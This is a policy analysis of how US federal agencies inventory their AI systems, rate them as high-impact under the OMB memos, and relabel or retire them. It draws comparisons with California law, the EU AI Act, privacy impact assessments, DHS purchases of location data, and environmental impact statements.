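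NASA's totals changed with how research was counted, so they misleadingly suggest that the agency nearly gave up AI and then embraced it again. Adding 407 entries in 2025 also did little to reveal danger. NASA says most of its AI is still in research or discovery, and it currently rates one use as high-impact, compared with none in the riskier categories a year earlier. The treatment of research has also affected the Energy Department's total, which rose in 2023, when the department cited a clarification of what to include, fell to 79 in 2024 and reached 340 in 2025.

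Some of the growth comes from new AI use. The IRS started 84 of its 126 active uses between June 2022 and June 2025, so better record-keeping cannot explain most of its increase. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings report, told FedScoop that the government-wide rise was "probably both" new use and better reporting, "and also NASA". Like New York City's record count of tools, the 69 percent and 105 percent figures do not separate new AI from newly reported AI. Separating them requires a search for unlisted systems, like the one GAO did at the IRS.

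### What clearer rules and public lists have achieved

Defenders of the inventory can point to real gains. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Call to Uphold OMB Guidance on Federal Agency Use Case Inventories* (2025) credits the 2024 guidance with dramatically improving the lists, because OMB tied them to a statutory definition of AI and made agencies distinguish ordinary uses from risky ones. According to the paper, reported uses rose by 200 percent to more than 1,700. A 200 percent rise fits the January total of 2,133 better, since FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* (2024) gives 710 for the year before. Growth in the total is still weak evidence of improvement, for the reasons NASA's case illustrates.

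Individual systems that came to light are better evidence. The IRS criminal investigators found OMB's 2025 instructions on commercial tools clearer than the previous year's, and planned to add seven uses. The SBA went from no reportable uses to 21 on its internal list once it asked the whole agency. After GAO raised the ID.me contract, the IRS began adding two entries for it. In the first two cases, clearer instructions or asking more people was enough to reveal systems, without a longer form.

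The 2024 lists also showed how far agencies were from meeting the safeguards for the systems they had rated as risky. CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024) reports that 206 of the 227 risky uses in the December version had received extensions of up to a year, most often for independent evaluations, mitigating emerging risks and impact assessments. Before these lists, outsiders had no practical way of learning about the delays. The inventory gave Congress and reporters a list of systems to ask about, though it did not fix any of them.

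Outsiders have used the lists in several ways. FedScoop found two tools at the Administration for Children and Families, part of the health department, that search job descriptions and grants for conflicts with President Trump's orders against diversity programmes. A false match could cost a grantee money, and people outside the agency can now ask how often that happens. Government Executive counted 25 mentions of Claude, Anthropic's model, mostly at the State Department and the health department. The administration has since ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's software, and the lists can help identify where they use it. Brookings compared the 2024 and 2025 lists and found that agencies had moved some risky uses into a lower category.

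Some discoveries have not depended on the lists. According to ExecutiveGov (2026), Senator Joni Ernst wrote to the SBA in 2024 to ask why it had not reported AI that it used against loan fraud. She could spot the omission because the agency had a duty to report and had publicly acknowledged using the tool. Researchers at George Mason University (2026) have tried to compare public accounts with official entries systematically. They gathered almost 28,000 items from 32 news outlets and more than 6,000 from 16 government websites, and used language models to filter out those that did not describe a federal use of AI or came from sources of low credibility. This left 122 news items and 57 government pages to compare with the official entries. An evaluator could use such a search to estimate, by capture-recapture, how many systems are missing from both the search and the official lists.

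### Signs of a bad inventory

A reader with only the list can still check whether it is fit for use. One warning sign is the lack of a stable identifier, a code that stays with an entry when its name changes. OMB requires these codes, but it lets agencies delete them from the public version, and some agencies do not maintain them. Brookings had to match entries by agency and name, which worked for just over 1,000 of the 2,133 uses on the 2024 list. For the rest, a reader cannot easily tell whether the agency renamed the system, shut it down or stopped reporting it. Agencies should mark discontinued uses as retired, so an entry that disappears without that mark needs an explanation.

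Some blank fields matter more than others. In more than half of all 2025 entries, agencies did not state whether they or a contractor had developed the AI, even though contractors supply many of the systems that agencies overlook. In 2022, agencies left out the stage of development in 346 cases, so readers could not tell whether those systems were already affecting anyone. Many high-impact entries lack answers about safeguards. Completed fields can also be wrong. The SBA gave 2025 operational dates for all seven uses on its first public list, then told GAO that they were in early development and had no end users.

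The same tool may also appear twice with different risk ratings. This can be correct because the rating depends on the use, and software that sorts office mail in one bureau may rank benefit claims in another. But if both entries describe the same purpose, one of the offices has probably made a mistake, and nobody has compared the entries. An agency can also make the opposite mistake and list different uses in a single entry. The IRS built a model to select tax returns for research audits, and two other units later adopted it to choose taxpayers for audits based on their risk of noncompliance. All three uses shared one entry. IRS officials defended this by saying the goal was similar, but GAO wanted separate entries so that the agency could weigh the risks of each use and decide whether it was high-impact.

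## Deciding which systems are high-risk

GAO wanted the IRS to split that entry because officials rate the risk of each use separately, and the rating determines most of the requirements that apply. If they rate a use as high-impact, the agency must apply the minimum practices or stop using the AI. If they rate it lower, M-25-21 requires none of those practices, so one answer on a form can exempt a harmful system from all of them.

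The person who decides whether a system is high-risk usually works for the office that wants it. OMB told agencies to let officials "at the lowest appropriate level" assess and accept the risks of AI, and encouraged agencies to choose people who answer for the programme's results. This makes sense because the rating depends on how staff use the AI's output, and a reviewer at headquarters can't tell from a description whether caseworkers check a score or copy it. But a high rating creates work for the programme, and the Dutch national audit office has warned that this gives programmes an incentive to rate systems low. Mackler (2026) objects in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* that agencies end up deciding how much scrutiny their own systems receive.

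Some agencies have groups that help decide which AI uses are high-risk. According to FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025), an Energy Department working group wrote a checklist for rating uses, and a Transportation Department committee advises the chief AI officer on each use's potential effects on rights and safety.

### One tool under two tests

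Suppose a federal police force receives 500 tips a day and has time to read 100. A tool scores the person named in each tip for the likelihood of serious crime and sorts the tips by score. An investigator reads from the top and decides whom to investigate.

The 2024 and 2025 memos both define the risky category by whether the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision. Brookings instead contrasts a 2024 test of whether AI would "control or significantly influence" an outcome with a 2025 test of whether it is "the principal basis" for one. The looser phrase comes from the 2024 list of uses that agencies had to presume risky. The important change between the memos was to that list.

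The 2024 list included law enforcement risk assessments of individuals. The tip tool's ranking significantly influences who comes under investigation, so the presumption applies to it. The agency could still argue that the ranking was not a principal basis for any decision, but only the chief AI officer could accept that argument, and the agency had to send OMB its justification and evidence within 30 days.

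The 2025 list has the same item but covers only AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision. The presumption is now nearly circular, because it applies only to systems that already meet the definition. The tool's owner can argue that the investigator reads each tip and decides based on its contents. OMB added a footnote that supports this argument, noting that AI can be part of a process in a listed category without being a principal basis for the result. The chief AI officer gets written notice, and under the memo's text, OMB sees the reasoning only on request.

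The owner may be right that the tool is only a sorting aid for the 100 tips that the investigator reads. But nobody reads the other 400, so they are set aside based on the score alone, even if one is about a child in danger.

The Office of Personnel Management's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (August 2026) gives the most detailed official reading of the test. It covers only hiring, but its reasoning about tools that rank job applicants also applies to tools that rank tips. Under this reading, the test depends on what actually justifies the decision. A ranking is a principal basis if the official simply ratifies it, even with a formal approval step, but not if the official reviews the application, reaches a conclusion from it and can trace the reasons to it. By this standard the tip tool is high-impact, because no official looks at the 400 lower-ranked tips.

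OPM's conditions are hard to meet without losing much of the benefit of AI ranking. The official has to be able to reach the same result from the source documents, and ranking saves little time if someone then reads everything the AI ranked. An agency that ranks thousands of applicants because it can't read all their applications would not meet the conditions. OPM still expects ranking to typically fall outside the category if officials meet the conditions, and it provides template wording with brackets for the agency to fill in.

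Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), has a real tool of this kind. According to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, a system bought from Palantir summarises each tip and recommends a case category so that staff can reach urgent tips sooner. DHS rates it as not high-impact. This rating is easier to defend than the one in the invented case, because the tool does not score people and analysts still review the tips. However, a tip in the wrong category may still wait too long.

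### How the labels changed between 2024 and 2025

Among the risky uses that Brookings could match between the two years' inventories, 175 kept the label under its new name and 32 lost it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and the downgraded uses included machine learning that triages threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of the downgrades, agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight uses gained the label, some of them in health care billing and diagnosis.

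The 32 are about 15 percent of the matched risky uses. In the invented chain of four rates, relabelling cancelled the gain from a better form once it reached one in six, or about 17 percent. The comparison is loose because nobody knows how many of the 32 were harmful, and it leaves out the 144 other risky uses from 2024 that Brookings could not match.

The number of labelled uses rose from 351 to 445, while their share of the inventory fell from 16.5 to 12.3 percent. NASA's hundreds of new research entries account for over a third of that fall, since the share without NASA is 13.9 percent. Departments also use the label at very different rates. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent register built from OMB's file, lists 215 high-impact uses out of 367 at the Department of Veterans Affairs and 2 out of 447 at the health department. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, whereas the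 health department mostly funds research, pays for care and regulates it, so some gap is natural, but one this large suggests that the two departments also apply the test differently.

Agencies put another 110 uses in a new category, "presumed high-impact" but determined not to be. Without those determinations, the high-impact total would have been 555, so officials' judgments removed about a fifth. DHS used this category heavily. In January 2026 it had 51 active high-impact uses and 46 that it had presumed high-impact and then cleared, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). One of the 46 is ELITE, a Palantir tool that extracts information from records such as warrants for deportation officers. DHS reasoned that the tool's outputs are "limited to normalized address data". But if officers use an address to find someone, a mistake could send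 them to the wrong home.

Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the principal-basis test is "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said it is hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision and much easier to tell whether it is part of the process. A test based on whether AI is part of the process would leave system owners less room for argument, but it would also cover a chatbot that helped draft a case summary, so reviewers would have many more harmless systems to examine.

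DHS was already reading "a principal basis" narrowly before the 2025 memo. In early 2025, while the Biden rules still applied, Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* described how DHS had first presumed that all immigration-related AI affected rights, then withdrew that presumption in many cases. DHS cleared a border system that tells people from animals and vehicles, apparently because an agent reviews the output before acting. Just Security pointed out that the wording is "a", not "the", so an important factor should be enough even if others mattered too. The 2025 memo kept "a", but officials and commentators often write "the", which is a stricter test. The new memo therefore can't explain all the downgrades, though it gave officials less reason to hesitate.

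Two parts of DHS labeled apparently similar search tools differently in the department's AI inventory, updated in July 2026. Officers at US Citizenship and Immigration Services use facial recognition to search a database of visa applicants for fraud. DHS removed the high-impact label from this use, explaining that it was an advanced search function, not a principal basis for any decision. The Transportation Security Administration, which screens air passengers, added the label to a screening tool called Answer Engine. Judging by its name, this tool also looks things up for staff who then decide. DHS gave no reason for adding the label, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

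### The deadline of April 3, 2026

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports what 28 agencies had done to meet the deadline for the minimum practices. The Labor Department had paused or discontinued all uses that fell short but did not name them. A State Department spokesperson said the department had decommissioned nothing, although its updated list showed one high-impact pilot as retired. Veterans Affairs answered the risk questions for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others back to pre-deployment or into retirement.

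An owner can avoid the duties by changing the system's deployment stage as well as its risk category, because OMB asks about safeguards only for fully deployed uses and exempts limited pilots from the practices.

Other agencies removed the high-impact label from some of their systems. The Energy Department had only two deployed uses with the label, both of them versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and it removed the label from both. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) removed the label from a records management system. The EPA's one remaining deployed high-impact use had not yet met all the requirements.

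Waivers were rare. None of the roughly 20 compliance plans that FedScoop found in 2025 confirmed that the agency had granted one. After the deadline, FedScoop identified a single waiver in use, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The Energy Department's chief AI officer had excused the tool from independent review, although the department didn't need a waiver because it had rated the tool as not high-impact.

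Relabelling is easier than getting a waiver, which probably explains much of this. For a waiver, the chief AI officer must personally approve a risk assessment of the specific system, tell OMB within 30 days and confirm every year that the waiver is still valid. To relabel a presumed use, another official only has to send written notice. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a summary and justification of both kinds of decision, but the 2025 reporting instructions set a publication date only for waivers.

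The Transportation, Commerce, Health, Justice and Homeland Security departments posted no update by the deadline. Justice and Homeland Security together account for 169 of the 445 high-impact uses. Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but agencies had been given a year's notice, and the Biden memo had asked for similar safeguards a year before that. When Homeland Security updated its list in July, it answered most of the risk questions but did not explain what safeguards had been in place between April and July.

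### Which changes removed risk

A system that stops running can no longer harm anyone, whatever the reason, but relabeling a system does not change its risk unless the first label was wrong or staff also changed how they use it.

| System | Change | Published reason | Reported effect on the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Score (ICE) | Retired | None reported | Ended |
| Résumé screening tool (ICE) | Retired | None reported | Ended |
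| Two Copilot uses (Energy) | High-impact label removed | None reported | None |
| Records management system (EPA) | High-impact label removed | None reported | None |
| Visa applicant database search (Citizenship and Immigration Services) | High-impact label removed | Search function, not a principal basis | None |
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity (Customs and Border Protection) | High-impact label removed | None | None |
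| Licence plate tool (ICE) | Moved from deployed back to pilot | None | None |

The clearest removal of risk is the retirement of the Hurricane Score, which ICE had used since February 2019 to predict which immigrants would abscond while their cases were pending. Mackler describes a feedback loop in which closer supervision raised a person's score, because the algorithm used the level of monitoring as an input, and the higher score could then justify even closer supervision. DHS had labelled the tool correctly under both memos, yet it stayed in use for well over a year after the first label. DHS has not said whether the requirements contributed to its retirement. Retiring a tool can also do harm. The Coast Guard retired a high-impact tool for detecting people in distress in the water, and if it worked, some rescues may now be slower.

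The Energy Department's downgrades have a possible innocent explanation. Copilot mostly drafts and summarises text, which OMB lists among the common uses that agencies need not report individually. Staff at Oak Ridge may have been too cautious the first time, and a reviewer who tests a drafting assistant for effects on civil rights has less time for a tool like the Hurricane Score. The EPA's records system may be a similar case. Correcting an overly cautious classification is a good use of the process, but the timing around the deadline makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether an agency was correcting a mistake or avoiding the requirements.

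Customs and Border Protection's downgrade is harder to excuse. The agency gave no reason and deleted the answers about safeguards that it had published for its traveller identity tool, according to FedScoop. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said that DHS discloses less about a system whenever it decides that the system is less risky. ICE also removed the safeguard answers for its licence plate tool, all of which had read "in-progress". ICE may have cut the tool back to a small trial, but the department had reported it as operational since September 2025, and only limited pilots are exempt.

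An agency could settle many of these cases with records of how often staff depart from the AI's recommendation and what they read before they decide. If investigators regularly open low-ranked tips and reject high-ranked ones, the owner's claim that the ranking is only an aid is believable. If they almost always follow the ranking, that could mean the tool is accurate or that nobody is checking it. Someone would have to independently review a sample of tips to find out.

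### California and the European Union

California's experience suggests that a broader definition is not enough to identify high-risk systems. A 2023 state law required the Department of Technology to list every high-risk automated decision system in state government. The law covers systems that "assist or replace" human judgment in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so a tool can qualify even if it is not a principal basis for the decision. In its first report, the department told legislators that state agencies had no such systems.

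The news site CalMatters pointed to apparent omissions. The state's prison system uses scores that predict whether people will reoffend, and its unemployment agency had used software to flag claims as possible fraud. The unemployment agency stopped payments on about 1.1 million claims around the end of 2020, and the legislature's analysts later found that more than half of them were legitimate. The Department of Technology had relied on agencies' own reports. Some agencies may have believed the law did not apply if a person made the decision after seeing the score, even though it covers tools that only assist with decisions. The total of zero therefore mostly reflects how agencies answered the question. Searching contracts or calling the offices that handle fraud and parole would have been a better test.

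The EU AI Act also lets the party responsible for a system argue that it is not high-risk, but with more limits. An annex lists sensitive uses, such as decisions on public benefits and certain police work. Under Article 6, a provider (whoever develops the system or has it developed) can exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence decisions. The exemption covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier decision patterns, or prepare for an assessment. The provider must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market or into use and show it to regulators on request. Regulators can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

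A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk under Article 6. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, such as by predicting their behaviour. A tool that sorted tips by subject might be exempt as preparation for an assessment, but the invented tip tool scores the people named in the tips. If it falls under one of the listed police uses, its owner can't exempt it because an investigator makes the final decision. An outsider can usually check whether a tool scores people much more easily than whether its score was a principal basis for a decision.

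Providers that exempt a system must also register it in the EU database. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping this duty, but the Council and the Parliament kept it in the amendments they negotiated in 2026. Those amendments also postponed the main duties for the listed uses to December 2027. There is no record yet of how often providers use the exemption or how often regulators overrule them.

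## Privacy impact assessments since 2002

Federal agencies have had to write impact assessments for their riskier AI only since 2024, so no one has had time to follow many systems from assessment to outcome. But agencies have been writing privacy impact assessments, which involve much the same task, for more than twenty years.

### What the law requires

The E-Government Act requires an agency to conduct a PIA before it introduces new technology that handles identifiable information, or before it starts a new electronic collection of such information in which it asks ten or more people the same questions. The agency's chief information officer or an equivalent official reviews the PIA.

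Congress left the details to OMB, which issued its guidance in September 2003, five months after agencies had to start conducting PIAs. According to *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan 2008), the guidance requires agencies to identify the threats to privacy, discuss alternatives and ways to reduce each risk, explain why they chose the final design, and say what choices they made "as a result of performing the PIA". If agencies reported those choices fully and honestly, anyone could use the published PIAs to count the systems that the requirement had changed.

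Changes to an existing system that call for a new PIA include moving paper records onto a computer, making anonymous data identifiable, and applying a technology that significantly alters how staff manage the information. An agency that added face matching to a photo database would probably need one. OMB wanted the effort put into a PIA to match the system's size and the sensitivity of its data, so a mailing list needs much less analysis than a criminal database.

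An agency with hundreds of systems needs a quick way to decide which require a full PIA. DHS uses a short review called a privacy threshold analysis, which records what a system does and what personal information it involves. The department's privacy staff then decide whether a full PIA must follow. This screening serves the same purpose as the high-impact rating for AI, except that people outside the programme make the decision. However, they can only screen the systems that someone sends them.

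The law gives the public little chance to influence a PIA. It does not provide for public consultation, and in 2006 a federal court let the Transportation Security Administration withhold draft PIAs for a passenger-screening system because the agency had not yet made its decision. OMB encouraged agencies to publish PIAs only after settling their budgets. Agencies also tend to treat buying software as an internal matter that, unlike a regulation, needs no proposed rule or comment period, so outsiders may first read about a system's risks when it is already running. OMB also let agencies decide whether to write a PIA when the personal information was about foreigners.

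### One technology at two departments

Bamberger and Mulligan compared how the State Department and DHS assessed plans in the mid-2000s to put radio chips, which a machine can read without contact, into travel documents. The two departments worked under the same law and guidance, and neither Congress nor the White House was watching their privacy impact assessments closely.

The State Department planned to put a chip in US passports that would hold the details printed on the data page and a digital photograph. Its staff had been discussing the danger of "skimming", in which a stranger reads the chip without the owner's knowledge, since at least January 2003. The PIA it published was a page and a half long and mentioned neither the radio chip nor any risk to privacy. The department asked for tests of the chip's vulnerability only in February 2005, several months after it finished the PIA and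 in the same month it published its proposed rule. In the rule, it dismissed encryption, arguing that the chip held nothing not already visible on the data page. But a hidden chip reader might pick out the Americans in a crowd without anyone opening a passport.

After critics objected, the State Department added shielding to the passport cover, locked the chip with a code so that only authorised readers could read it, and encrypted the transmission. The programme started a year late, and the department never reconsidered whether to use a radio chip. Outside criticism led to the changes that the PIA was supposed to prompt. The critics had an advantage they would lack for most systems, because the department had to publish a proposed rule for passports.

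DHS wanted radio tags in the paper form that foreign visitors carry, so that readers at land crossings could record who had left the country. Each tag would hold only a number that linked to a record in a database. The department's PIAs for the wider visitor-tracking programme, US-VISIT, were 48 single-spaced pages long by one of Bamberger and Mulligan's counts and 41 by another. They described how data would flow and who would have access to it, and charted the threats and safeguards. The department's chief privacy officer met privacy and immigration groups, and their concerns influenced later PIAs and the design. DHS could have done much less, since most of the people affected were foreigners.

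DHS abandoned the tags in February 2007. Tests at five crossings had shown that they were unreliable, and GAO had pointed out that they could not confirm that the person leaving was the person who had entered. Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the PIA process contributed greatly to the scrutiny that ended the project. That may be true, but DHS would probably have dropped the tags even without a PIA because they could not reliably track people. The case is better evidence that DHS considered privacy while designing the system than that a PIA stopped a harmful one.

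### Why the assessments differed

Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the difference mainly to the people and structure at DHS. Congress had given the new department a privacy officer by statute, the first in the federal government. The officer, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, had done the same job at a technology company and reported directly to the secretary, Tom Ridge. She maintained that neither the department nor the White House could edit her office's reports or PIAs, and she used the threat of telling Congress or the press to get cooperation. At the State Department, the official responsible for privacy was an assistant secretary with other main duties.

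Expertise also mattered. Kelly hired lawyers and technologists, some of whom had negotiated with the European Union over privacy, and placed privacy officers inside the operating units, including US-VISIT. Privacy offices elsewhere had mostly grown out of offices that answered records requests, whose staff knew how to check compliance with a statute but had less practice questioning a technology's design. DHS was also only a few years old, so its privacy office developed along with the department and did not have to fight established habits.

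Outside supervision was weak, so Kelly persuaded Ridge to create a committee of experts from companies and universities. It met every quarter, set its own agenda and called in officials to explain their projects. Bamberger and Mulligan cite psychological research finding that people think harder about objections when they must justify a decision to an audience whose views they do not know. Officials who faced this committee had more reason to look for problems than those who only had to fill in a form.

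This explanation is plausible, but two cases cannot separate the effects of independence, expertise, culture and outside scrutiny, because DHS had all of them and the State Department had little of any. Much of the account of Kelly's independence also comes from an interview with Kelly. Mulligan had co-written a critical study of the passport chip, and one of the two professors was still waiting for the State Department to release its test results. The comparison of page counts is also weaker than it looks, because the DHS PIAs that the article cites date from 2004 and the department finished its feasibility study of the tags in January 2005, so some of those pages may have had nothing to do with radio chips.

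Comparing the quality of DHS's PIAs before and after Kelly left might have been a better test, but Bamberger and Mulligan did not do this. After she left, the department went ten months without a privacy officer, a new secretary moved authority over privacy policy to another office, and the next privacy officer took a narrower view of the job. Bamberger and Mulligan treat this as a sign that the earlier success depended on particular people.

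The official statistics rank the two departments in the opposite order. In OMB's report for fiscal year 2006, DHS lacked compliant PIAs for 76 percent of the systems that needed one, while the State Department reported coverage of 151 percent. The Agriculture Department reported 127 percent and the housing department 254 percent, apparently because agencies understood the terms differently. But half of the PIAs on the State Department's list were not available to the public, and the department had issued none for some sensitive border programmes.

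The 76 percent still matters because the department could write a model PIA for a prominent programme but had no compliant PIA for most of its systems. Some of the neglected systems posed risks, so the gap was not simply a sensible use of a small staff. GAO found that DHS had developed a data-mining tool called ADVISE without assessing its privacy risks, and warned that adding the missing protections later could be expensive.

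### What privacy officials told GAO

GAO surveyed the privacy officials of 24 large agencies between 2021 and 2022 and interviewed experts from smaller agencies, universities and advocacy groups. GAO's *Privacy* (2022) reports how many of the 24 agencies found privacy impact assessments "generally beneficial" for each of seven purposes.

| Purpose | Agencies, of 24 |
|---|---|
| Managing privacy risks | 22 |
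| Affecting system design | 20 |
| Complementing information security | 19 |
| Informing the public | 18 |
| Assessing new technologies | 18 |
| Educating staff about privacy | 14 |
| Improving cost, schedule or performance | 13 |

These results are favourable, and the outside experts largely agreed. Two described a PIA as a "speed bump" that keeps an agency from making a bad decision without thinking about it. Another said a PIA may be the only public document that adequately describes a particular system.

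The officials were much less positive about how the process runs. Only six agencies said they always began a PIA early enough to affect the design, and the other 18 said they sometimes did. One agency reported that its staff often wrote the PIA when the system was mostly or fully complete. Another normally started at least 90 days before the system received its security approval, which leaves time to fix a setting but not to choose a different system. Experts told GAO that a late PIA tends to describe the programme as it stands. Several said that earlier discussions with privacy staff would improve PIAs more than any other change.

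Thirteen agencies did not always know about all the systems that needed a PIA, and one of the 13 never did. Privacy offices often learn about a system when it goes through security approval. A system can miss that step if staff sign up for an online service or put existing technology to a new use. Agencies leave some AI tools out of their inventories for the same reason, which suggests that a separate privacy process has not solved the problem of finding systems.

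Thirteen agencies could not always make programme offices complete their PIAs. Some blamed the lack of any penalty. One said the number of PIAs made it harder to follow up on each one. Experts gave examples of systems with significant effects on privacy that had run for years without an accurate PIA.

The survey respondents run the PIA process, so they were partly grading their own work when they described its benefits. GAO's report does not count the systems that agencies changed or cancelled because of a PIA. The respondents' admissions of failure are more credible, since a privacy official gains little by saying that the office doesn't know about some systems. But these answers may also be biased, because 21 of the 24 agencies said they were short of resources, and an office that wants more staff and authority has a reason to emphasise obstacles.

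The answers also leave open how often PIAs make a difference. At least 14 of the 20 agencies that credited PIAs with improving design also said they sometimes started them too late to do so. Both answers can be true if only an agency's early PIAs help. But "sometimes" could mean one PIA in ten or nine in ten, and the value of the requirement depends on which. Collecting agencies' answers to OMB's old question about the choices they made because of the PIA would show how often PIAs make a difference.

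In the survey, 16 agencies considered their PIA forms flexible enough for new tools, including AI, but 20 had difficulty applying privacy rules to new technology, and 13 of these said they lacked guidance or expertise. A form can be flexible because its questions are so general that they fit anything, but such questions will not help an inexperienced official work out what to look for in a machine learning model.

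Some agencies asked for more standard templates and examples to copy. OMB's privacy staff encouraged sharing but doubted that one form could suit every system, and said that a PIA was not a "check-the-box" tool. GAO thought that shared material for common types of system would free staff to concentrate on the unusual ones. That seems right for payroll software, but staff may also reuse the payroll answers for systems that only resemble it.

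### Phone location data bought without assessments

Many phone apps report the phone's location along with an advertising identifier, a code that lets advertisers recognise the same device across apps. Data brokers collect these reports and sell access to them. An investigator who buys access can see which phones were at a certain place, which ones travelled together, and where a phone was at night. The data don't include names, but a phone's usual night-time address often reveals its owner. The government would ordinarily need a warrant to demand such data from a phone company.

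Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of DHS, tested location data from online advertising in a pilot. *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements* (Cox, 2026) reported on an internal document about the practice, which *DHS quietly built pathway to track Americans through advertising data economy* (Biometric Update, 2026) identified as the pilot's privacy threshold analysis. The department's privacy staff had concluded that the pilot was privacy sensitive and would need a full PIA before any wider use. The screening therefore identified the risk, but CBP used location data from December 2018 to September 2023 and did not publish a PIA for it until 2024.

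The department's inspector general reported in September 2023 that CBP, ICE and the Secret Service had all bought or used the data without approved PIAs, which violated the E-Government Act and the department's own policies. The auditors identified nine contracts from fiscal years 2019 and 2020 and blamed weak internal controls and too little oversight by the privacy office. They also found that employees shared passwords, supervisors failed to review logs that could reveal misuse, and at least one employee had used the data to track coworkers.

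A PIA might have prevented some of this. The agency would have had to explain who could search the data and how it would catch abuse, and a privacy reviewer could have asked whether anybody read the logs. But CBP has said that its users had to sign rules of behaviour, and a PIA could have described such rules accurately without anyone following them. The stronger argument for the requirement is that it gave the auditors a clear rule to apply. They only had to prove that the agencies had bought location data without the document the law requires, not that buying it was wrong.

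The inspector general recommended that the agencies stop using the phone location data until they had approved privacy impact assessments (PIAs). ICE at first refused, and DHS called the data "an important mission contributor". In January 2024 ICE said it had stopped, but it still had a draft PIA under review, according to FedScoop's *ICE pursuing privacy approvals related to controversial phone location data* (2024). Civil rights advocates saw this as a mixed message. It could also be a good sign, since an agency is supposed to obtain a PIA before resuming a practice.

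Customs and Border Protection (CBP) let its contracts for commercial location data expire and later published a privacy impact assessment covering the years in which it had bought the data. The assessment came too late to influence the purchases, but it was still useful because it disclosed that CBP was using the location data it had kept, according to FedScoop's *CBP issues privacy impact assessment for past commercial telemetry data usage* (2024).

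ICE may have started buying Americans' location data again. In March 2026 a group of lawmakers led by Senator Ron Wyden asked the inspector general to investigate. They pointed to a 2025 no-bid contract that included licences for Webloc, a location tool. Biometric Update reported that ICE had cancelled a congressional briefing on the contract in February and had not explained why. DHS had expected to finish a department-wide policy on such data by the end of June 2024, but the inspector general's recommendation to write one was still open in September 2026.

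That month Loftus (2026) reported in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* that the government had never published the required PIA for ELITE, the Palantir tool for deportation officers. ICE had also given new employees access to the app before they passed their background checks. Because DHS had decided that ELITE was not high-impact, the tool did not have to meet the minimum practices for AI. DHS may have an unpublished PIA, since agencies can withhold sensitive ones, but outsiders could not check whether it covers who gets access.

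Intelligence agencies are exempt from the AI inventory, but in one respect they now disclose more about their data purchases than federal law enforcement does. In September 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published its first report on the commercial data that intelligence agencies buy, with figures on how much of it is sensitive. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, argues that Congress should require the same of federal law enforcement. Regular reports would not depend on each programme office deciding to begin a PIA, but they could not replace PIAs because they would come after the purchase.

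### Environmental impact statements and the power to enforce

Congress modelled the PIA roughly on the environmental impact statement, which the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires before federal action that would significantly affect the environment. Agencies must describe the likely harm, the harm they cannot avoid, and the alternatives. The act's early history resembles the PIA's. Its drafters assigned nobody to enforce it and left each agency to set its own procedures. Many agencies resisted, and a 1976 study of twenty agencies found wide differences in how they complied.

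Environmental impact statements then gained two kinds of enforcement that PIAs never had. An executive order in 1970 strengthened the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, which issued three increasingly detailed sets of guidelines and worked with agencies to apply them. Judges also read the law broadly and blocked projects whose statements were missing or inadequate. The published statements gave environmental groups the information they needed to sue. An agency that skipped the analysis risked a long delay and bad publicity, so its managers had a reason to hire people who could do it properly.

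Bamberger and Mulligan report that many people inside and outside the agencies came to see the National Environmental Policy Act as a success, and that agency employees credited the courts and the White House. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote in 1976 that court decisions were the source of the law's success. If enforcement explains that success, the PIA's poor record may be due more to missing enforcement than to a weakness of written assessments in general. The inspector general could only recommend that ICE stop using location data, whereas a judge who found an environmental statement missing could have ordered the agency to stop.

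The evidence for that success has weaknesses. Part of it comes from the agencies' own employees and from a 1997 review by the Council, which was assessing the system it ran. Better compliance with the procedure also doesn't show that the procedure helped the environment. Congress passed strict pollution laws in the same period, and public concern about the environment was high, so agencies might have changed a good deal without the statements.

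Critics have attacked the law from the beginning. Joseph Sax, a prominent environmental lawyer, predicted in 1973 that such laws would produce little except material for law reviews and contracts for environmental consultants. Court enforcement probably made agencies take the statements more seriously, but it also encouraged them to write for judges. An agency can protect itself by covering every conceivable effect, including trivial ones, which makes the important risks harder to find. Power feared something similar from auditing.

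The Council reported in 2020 that agencies had taken four and a half years on average to complete an environmental impact statement. Opponents can also use a lawsuit to hold up a project that would benefit the environment overall, such as a railway or a wind farm. Bagley's complaint that nobody counts the projects lost to procedure applies here. If each new piece of government software had to wait four years, much of it would be out of date on arrival. Nobody proposes such a wait for PIAs, but the example suggests that the power to stop a project should come with a short deadline and a limit on which systems it covers.

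The environmental regime has lost much of its strength. In 2025 the Council withdrew its binding regulations, and the Supreme Court, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, told judges to defer substantially to agencies about what a statement should contain. Agencies still have to write the statements, so changes in their quality over the next few years will be a useful test of how much enforcement mattered.

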